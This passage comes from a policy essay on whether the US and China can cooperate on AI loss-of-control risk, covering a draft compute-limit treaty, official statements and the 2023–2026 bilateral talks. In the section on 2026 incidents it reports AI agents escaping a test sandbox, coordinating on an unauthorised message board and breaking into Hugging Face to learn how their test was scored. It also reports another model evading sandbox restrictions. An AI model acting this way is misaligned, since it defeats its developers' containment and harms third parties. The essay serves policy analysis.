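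Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident reveals nothing sensitive, but reporting an actual incident might. A government that warned its rival that a model had escaped from a sealed test network would also reveal that it had a model capable of escaping. The report might expose a weakness that an enemy could exploit. To limit the damage, the government could withhold how developers built the system and share what it was doing and how to block it, which would often be the information the other country needed most.

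States could begin by exchanging published tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, which are less sensitive than tests of cyber-attack skills. Sharing test results would require more trust or more checking. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* suggests that governments might have to accept inspections or report data-centre activity to an international body.

States can agree to restrict one use of AI without giving up much if nobody checks compliance. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says even this took more than a year to negotiate, though he thinks hardly any reasonable person would favour the alternative. The agreement revealed no secrets because it had no means of verification. To verify it, each side would have to show the other how its nuclear command systems worked, which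 is among the most sensitive information a state holds.

The rule is also narrower than it sounds. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect the armed services' command systems, including nuclear command and communications, and use AI to sort information for commanders. A human could still make the final decision, but would base it on information that a machine had selected.

### A draft treaty to stop dangerous training

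A verified restraint agreement would require the most disclosure and sacrifice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a detailed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

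The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. These limits are low enough to ban new models trained with as much computation as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures.

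The draft also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². The limit would therefore do much more to prevent prohibited training than to prevent smaller runs that needed approval.

A limit on computing power would weaken over time, because better methods have been reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what had previously taken 27 times as much. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They would allow only approved methods in monitored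 training runs.

To find the chips, governments would use intelligence agencies, sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices will later replace some of these inspections. Governments would also interview AI researchers to check for banned work. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

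Coe and Vaynman worry about this kind of monitoring. Data centres may hold commercial and military secrets, and interviews would give each side's spies a chance to recruit the other's scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think the danger from superintelligence is worse.

The enforcement provisions make this problem harder. They begin with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and export controls, but countries could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project to build superintelligence. A government that reported where its chips were would therefore tell its rival where to strike if the agreement broke down. But without that information, neither side could be confident that the other had stopped.

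An executive council would oversee the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The head of a technical body could change the limits in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. The council would also approve inspections of suspected violations. Because the council would act by consensus, either power could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The other power would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which both are expected to use under the draft.

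### Giving up a danger or giving up a lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the treaty. They answer that nobody would benefit from a superintelligence that escaped control, so all countries would be giving up the same danger. They also think the lead is short, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

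This answer works better for superintelligence than for the other systems the treaty would ban. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the treaty would set a low limit, below the size of some models already in use. Many systems above the limit might be controllable and very useful to armies and intelligence services. States would have to give those up, and the loss would matter most to the country that expected to build them first. Better evidence about where the danger begins might allow a higher limit, which would reduce this loss.

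The draft lets countries keep using existing models, so it would freeze the American lead instead of erasing it. China might object to this just as strongly. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have left Chinese officials wary of deals that might keep their country in second place.

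Withdrawing the larger existing models would narrow the gap between the two countries, but the leading country would lose systems it already had. Either government could reject terms that made both safer if it feared the other would gain more.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the full treaty now. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter limits as political support grows. They think neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that leaders who understood the risk would be willing to act.

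## What governments and experts say about the danger

A shared danger can influence a government only if the government believes in it. The government must also think its rival believes in it, because a rival that isn't afraid has less reason to keep an agreement. Washington and Beijing have both said much more about AI since mid-2025, and AI agents have broken into computer systems without permission.

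### Where American and Chinese documents agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The study leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. Researchers who read both languages sorted 430 passages by risk or policy, then graded how far the two countries agreed on each. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material matched, "moderate" that it overlapped somewhat but had important differences, and "weak" that most of it differed in meaning or emphasis.

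| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lacking information about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
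| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Loss of control comes under "dangerous capabilities", along with cyber-attacks, mass persuasion and help with making weapons. That category's "moderate" grade is largely due to fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, which the American documents discuss far more. The bottom row is also discouraging for a treaty, because incident notification depends on disclosing information and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends on controlling computing power.

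The grades are judgements that two of the researchers made separately and then reconciled by discussion, without a formal measure of consistency. By their count, companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The comparison describes the spring of 2024, and Chinese officials have written much more about loss of control since then.

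### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

China's internet regulator oversaw publication of a national AI safety framework in September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that a future system would obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The 2025 edition described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before such behaviour, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 edition.

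TC260, the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, released the third edition of its guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. In the Chinese preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether AI will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. The committee also makes promoting AI innovation the "first" task. None of the three editions binds developers.

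Senior Chinese leaders have used similar language. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. A month later, in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, repeated Xi's point and warned that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

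Some of this concern now appears in regulation. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

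Policymakers in Beijing, however, mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a version of the same Reuters report. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. A report on agents by Chinese standards experts deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

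The word "control" is also ambiguous in these texts. A government that wants AI to obey its operators may be worried about a runaway system or about a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions. It may also be criticising its rival. In March 2026, when asked about the Pentagon's reported demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, China's defence ministry said that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

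### Joint statements by scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than either government through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of talks. In their Ditchley statement, they called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In the Beijing statement that followed, they set out red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. In July 2025 they signed the "Shanghai Consensus", calling again for red lines and also for research into systems that are safe by design.

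The scientists who sign such statements are self-selected and cannot make commitments for anyone else, but some Chinese scientists who share their concern have access to the country's leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

Chinese research on the subject has also grown. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia report, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites newer Concordia figures showing that monthly output rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. More papers mean that more scientists take the problem seriously or can get funding for it, but they do not show that the work is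 succeeding. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated.

### Expert estimates of the risk

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This is high compared with the surveys of AI researchers used in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the median estimate for extinction was closer to 5%.

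Forecasters are much less worried. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months without coming much closer to agreement.

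A government could therefore find a respected expert to support almost any estimate from well under 1% to more than 10%. In the worked example with hostility and a common danger, a state preferred to race whenever it put the risk of racing alone below 10%, so this disagreement could decide what a government does. The experts' estimates are not directly comparable with that 10% threshold, though, because they cover different periods and include several ways AI might cause a disaster. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate any of these numbers.

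### What American officials say

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. American officials became more dismissive of safety after President Trump returned to office. Vice President Vance said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

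In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes their main concerns as cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the two documents as a sign that the US and Chinese governments are converging on AI safety. But most of these concerns are about people who use AI to do harm, and a government can take them seriously while doubting that an AI system would act against its own developers.

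Trump's remarks suggest such doubt. In September 2026 he called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China overtake the United States. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has often said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins", which mostly leaves out the possibility that both countries could lose. His administration had nevertheless agreed in May to resume official talks with China on AI.

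### Safety as another name for containment

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

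Most of the reaction in Beijing was to the second half of this argument. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily*, also state-run, described the calls for moderation by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Within about two days, Chinese commentators had attacked the slowdown as a way to hold China back, while Trump had objected that it would let China get ahead.

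Chinese officials acknowledged the danger even as they objected. The third safety framework, which warns about AI that improves itself, appeared on the same day as Guo's complaint. The next day, ETV Bharat reports, Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Chinese officials seem to have objected mainly to American companies setting the terms and to a slowdown that would keep China behind.

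They had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei did want the United States to stay ahead, and American officials have used "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on advanced AI would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. Thorbecke reports that before the talks resumed, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety discussions could become another attempt at containment. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in the July speech in which he called for human control of AI.

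Officials on each side also describe the other side's AI as a danger in itself. On 13 September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten Chinese infrastructure. He also feared that AI in hostile hands would endanger the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), interpreted the two governments' public statements as showing growing scepticism of each other's AI strategies, with each regarding the other as the problem.

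If both governments feared runaway AI wherever it was built, each would gain something by restraining itself. But a government that fears only its rival's AI wants the rival to hold back while it builds more capable systems itself.

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that the two countries understand many of the same risks but do not trust each other to act responsibly, so officials judge any proposal first by whether it helps the other side. She adds that Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western diplomats expect rules and transparency to build it. If she is right, the view that politics comes first has strong support in Beijing. She does not accept its full conclusion, since she favours exchanging information about AI failures even though she thinks trust is unrealistic for now.

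### The agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

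No developer intended this, so it is a clear case of misalignment. Whether it was also loss of control depends on the definition. It does not meet the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people stopped the agents. It comes closer to meeting the broader European definition, because for a time OpenAI could not reliably direct its own agents.

In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sealed test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The incident gave governments evidence that Chinese models, like American ones, can misbehave.

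Some Chinese officials treated such behaviour as a danger in itself. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. Wang's warning closely matches what happened at Hugging Face, and concerns how models behave rather than who owns them. Chen's essay, less than two weeks later, was mainly about what hostile people could do with American models.

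The incident also became an argument for Chinese technology. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the break-in because tighter restrictions on American models made them less useful for this work. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Chinese developers say this helps defenders, although it also helps anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards. Xiao goes a little further than Hugging Face, writing that the model helped contain the escaped agent, and sees this as proof that countries need each other when AI fails.

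In the United States, OpenAI was the obvious culprit, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company, according to Axios. The investigation was reasonable, but it treats the break-in as one company's failure, which better security and tougher rules at home could fix without China's help. Trump's "conspiracy" remark came two months after the attack, so the attack evidently had not persuaded him that the technology itself needed slowing. The attack also cannot explain why the two governments agreed to talk, since they had already done so in May.

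The developer and the victim of the attack were both based in the United States, so Chinese officials did not have to decide whether an American system had attacked China deliberately or by accident. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, warns that when trust is low, a government could easily mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and that AI acts too fast to allow much time for checking. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, officials there would have had to rely on OpenAI's explanation.

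### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

A government may warn about AI without being very afraid of it. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance and has founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so its speeches about shared dangers also support its claim to a role in writing the rules. Company leaders who call their systems dangerous may be sincere, but they are also telling customers and investors that the systems are powerful.

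A government may also be more afraid than it admits. A president who admitted to fearing runaway AI would give the other side a reason to demand more in negotiations. Trump may also have reason to hide any fear from voters and technology companies. His approval of talks with China suggests he thinks there is something to discuss, though he may fear hackers rather than the AI systems themselves.

Neither government has a single opinion. Wang and Chen, who both serve the Chinese state, described different dangers within two weeks of each other. A standards committee may include a paragraph about self-improving AI because a few of its experts insisted on it. Foreign readers cannot easily tell how many people in authority agree with the paragraph, or whether those people would give anything up because of it.

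Each government nevertheless has to judge the other largely by these statements. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing about safety to "assume the worst". They would learn more from actions that involve a sacrifice. If China's standard for AI agents takes effect and delays profitable products, American officials will have better evidence of Chinese concern than any speech by Xi could provide. The evidence from Chinese companies is mixed so far. According to Concordia, only five of the country's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their models over the past year.

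## What the US-China talks of 2023 to 2026 show

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, with long gaps, since 2023. Their talks are the most direct test so far of what a shared danger from AI can lead rivals to do. The test is small, with about half a dozen results, and relations between the two countries changed a great deal during the talks.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories warned of harm from AI but did not bind themselves to prevent it. Washington had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before the summit. Two weeks after it, President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should talk about AI and that their armed forces should resume contacts.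 China had broken off the military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day the White House announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks, like earlier talks on climate, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the White House and the State Department treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

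In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported, but it did not take place before Biden left office. The channel then disappeared in the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Biden and Xi had reached one understanding before that. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed to the rule on human control of nuclear weapons. China had never endorsed such a rule before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement was not a treaty, and it required no change in US policy because the Biden administration had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

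The meeting in Lima was civil but far from friendly. Xi attacked American export controls in his opening remarks, and Biden complained about China's trade practices and its support for Russia's arms industry. Official talks on nuclear weapons had resumed briefly a year earlier and then stalled. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Pentagon expected China to go from 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. About two weeks after the meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and Beijing banned exports to the United States of several metals used in chipmaking.

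The Lima agreement is the best example in these talks of a deal that did not depend on improved relations between the US and China, but it also shows how little such a deal may require.

### The trade war and the Beijing summit

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments held no official talks devoted to AI that year.

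Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 30 October 2025. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the truce suspended the higher tariffs until 10 November 2026. Washington also put off a rule extending its export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until the same date. So the United States was willing to bargain over some export controls when it wanted trade concessions, but it has shown no such willingness in the AI talks.

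Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had also agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The announcement set no agenda and contained no commitments.

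In the run-up to the summit, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms it accused of supplying satellite images to help Iran strike American forces. It also penalised Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing told companies to ignore those sanctions. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) also reports that federal prosecutors unsealed charges 48 hours before Trump landed, accusing the mayor of a Californian city of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

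The two sides first planned to discuss the misuse of AI rather than the danger of a runaway AI system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took charge of the talks on the American side, said in May that they would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Rivals can discuss this more easily because each can oppose terrorists without admitting that its own laboratories might be dangerous.

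Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In late July, according to Quartz (2026), the two governments had still not settled the date, place, delegations or agenda, and China was about to spend another month deciding which ministries to send. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Kratsios met China's science minister at the end of the summer at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies.

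The formal talks took place on 19–20 September. According to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, they were the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI since Trump's return. The same teams held them alongside that month's trade negotiations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

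### The Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for what he called his first state visit to the United States in 11 years. The two governments announced an AI dialogue and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the two. They match closely except in vocabulary. The American version refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese version uses the ordinary term.

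The United States and China promised to create the channel, but neither text gave a date for opening it or said what either country would have to report. The dialogue's only deadline was for its next exchange, in November.

The AI agreements were a small part of a larger package. The governments extended their trade truce by two months and backed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They did not resolve the harder disputes. China wanted a permanent end to American arms sales to Taiwan and easier access to advanced chips, and it had resisted American pressure to use its influence over Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

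Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump seemed mainly concerned to protect the American lead, which he put at one to two years. He told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Taken literally, his remark about not opening up would rule out much of the technical exchange on the third step of the scale, and his remark about brakes would rule out the restraint agreement at the top.

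### Shenzhen and the rule on military decisions

Bessent was more hopeful about technical exchange. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against overestimating how far American and Chinese interests coincide.

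Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies (APEC), and agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability" relationship.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. He said humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This rule goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would be the most ambitious result of the talks so far if both governments meant the same thing by it.

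China has been less specific. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention a military rule. This omission is not a denial, since the account appeared the day before Bessent's interview and covers the whole meeting in a few paragraphs. But after Lima, China's summary had repeated the point about nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is the firmer of the two on the public evidence.

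The wording also leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Under the looser reading, an air force officer could authorise a day of attacks and let software choose every target. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

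The rule is unlikely to change what the American armed forces do. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is about as demanding as the rule Bessent described. On 30 September, less than two months before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

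Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the summit, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. These statements are compatible if Trump means rules that each country writes for itself. They leave little room for inspectors or any international body with power over American laboratories.

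### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the part of these agreements that deals most directly with loss of control, but its details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Those gaps would matter if, for example, an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its test environment and got into an American hospital's network, forcing the hospital to turn patients away.

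Beijing can warn Washington about an AI accident only if it knows the accident has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, a company that fears punishment or bad publicity may keep quiet, and its government would learn of the accident from the victim.

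Officials in Beijing would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the September announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The hospital incident would meet both tests. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. An advantage of Triolo's test is that a government could send its warning before anyone was hurt.

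An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health portal this year. It is unclear whether the US or China would have to tell the other about an accident in a third country, although an escaped system could easily reach them next.

Someone at the other end has to answer and understand the message. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institute. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. The governments have published no arrangement for such staff or for alerting the leaders. They also haven't promised to warn each other within any particular time, whereas the American and Soviet governments agreed in 1971 to report certain nuclear accidents to each other immediately.

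Washington might also suspect that the hospital had been attacked on purpose. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes that the channel handle malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state actors, and leave clearly hostile acts by the other state to other channels. Sisson would count deliberate attacks as one of the two main types of incident. In the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was an attack, so a channel that excluded attacks would work badly unless the victim could use it to ask what had happened before deciding whether to blame anyone.

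Beijing would have to be confident that its warning would not be used against it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful through periods of tension, depending on how it protects sensitive information. Chinese officials have a particular reason to worry about admitting an accident after their country's experience over COVID-19. The two governments could agree to treat a prompt warning as evidence of good faith, or not to publish each other's reports, but so far they have announced no such agreement.

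Regular use would help with several of these problems. The logogram proposal calls for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that staff know the system and one another. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue with a narrow scope. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea, and argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such meetings when both see practical value in them.

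However, China cancelled the maritime talks, along with other contacts, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Moscow and Washington kept their hotline open through much worse periods, but Beijing has tended to cut off communication when it is angry. It could do the same with an AI channel, just when a misunderstanding was most likely.

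### Where the results fall on the scale

None of these results is legally binding, and none comes with any means of verification.

| Meeting | Result | Step | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm | 1 | Poor; new chip controls two weeks before |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One exchange of views | 1 | Steadier; new American tariffs the same day |
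| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | 4, unverified | Civil; disputes over chips, trade and Russia |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks on AI | 1 | Trade truce; new sanctions shortly before |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, and a plan for an incident channel | 1, and 2 in principle | Tariff cuts; disputes over Taiwan, chips and Iran |
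| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | 4, unverified | Plan for steadier relations; new chip controls three days before |

The two governments reached the fourth step, a promise to keep humans in command, before they had finished the second, an incident channel. This makes sense because the promise requires no new office and reveals no secrets, and a government can interpret it loosely. A working incident channel would require officials to admit failures to a rival.

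The third step remains a hope. Bessent had expected an exchange of testing practices, but neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor his reported remarks afterwards mention one. Trump's reluctance to "open it up" may be part of the reason, and so may a lack of time.

The talks have produced nothing at the fifth step. The United States limits what Chinese developers can train by denying them chips, without China's consent and without limiting itself. As long as American officials think this is working, they have less reason to accept a limit that would apply to both countries. Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If they caught up, the United States could no longer restrain Chinese developers this way, and a negotiated limit might look more attractive.

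### A shared danger or a thaw

US-China relations in 2026 are hard to call simply hostile. Trump and Xi met three times, with a fourth meeting due in December, and Trump spoke of a "truly great friendship". Yang and Wang report Xi's view that relations are stable on the whole and improving. A follower of Gray could say that the AI agreements came, as usual, after political relations had improved.

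The gap in official talks in 2025 supports this. The danger from AI did not shrink that year, but the talks stopped while the tariffs rose and resumed after the truce. The Treasury secretary then ran them alongside his trade negotiations, and every result came out at a summit with trade on the agenda. Writing after the Beijing summit, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) linked the opening on AI to the leaders' new vision of strategic stability.

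The change of government in Washington could also explain the gap. The officials who had run the Geneva talks left with Biden, and the new administration was dismissive of AI safety. If American leaders saw little danger in 2025, the silence is better evidence of their beliefs than of the effect of hostility. The change of government and the trade war happened within weeks of each other, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed to the gap.

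The timing of the 2026 talks also seems to reflect diplomacy more than fear, since a badly frightened government would probably have sought talks sooner. Bessent's timeline of four to eight weeks would have put the first meeting in June or early July. It took place only in the week before Xi's visit, even though the attack on Hugging Face had come in mid-July.

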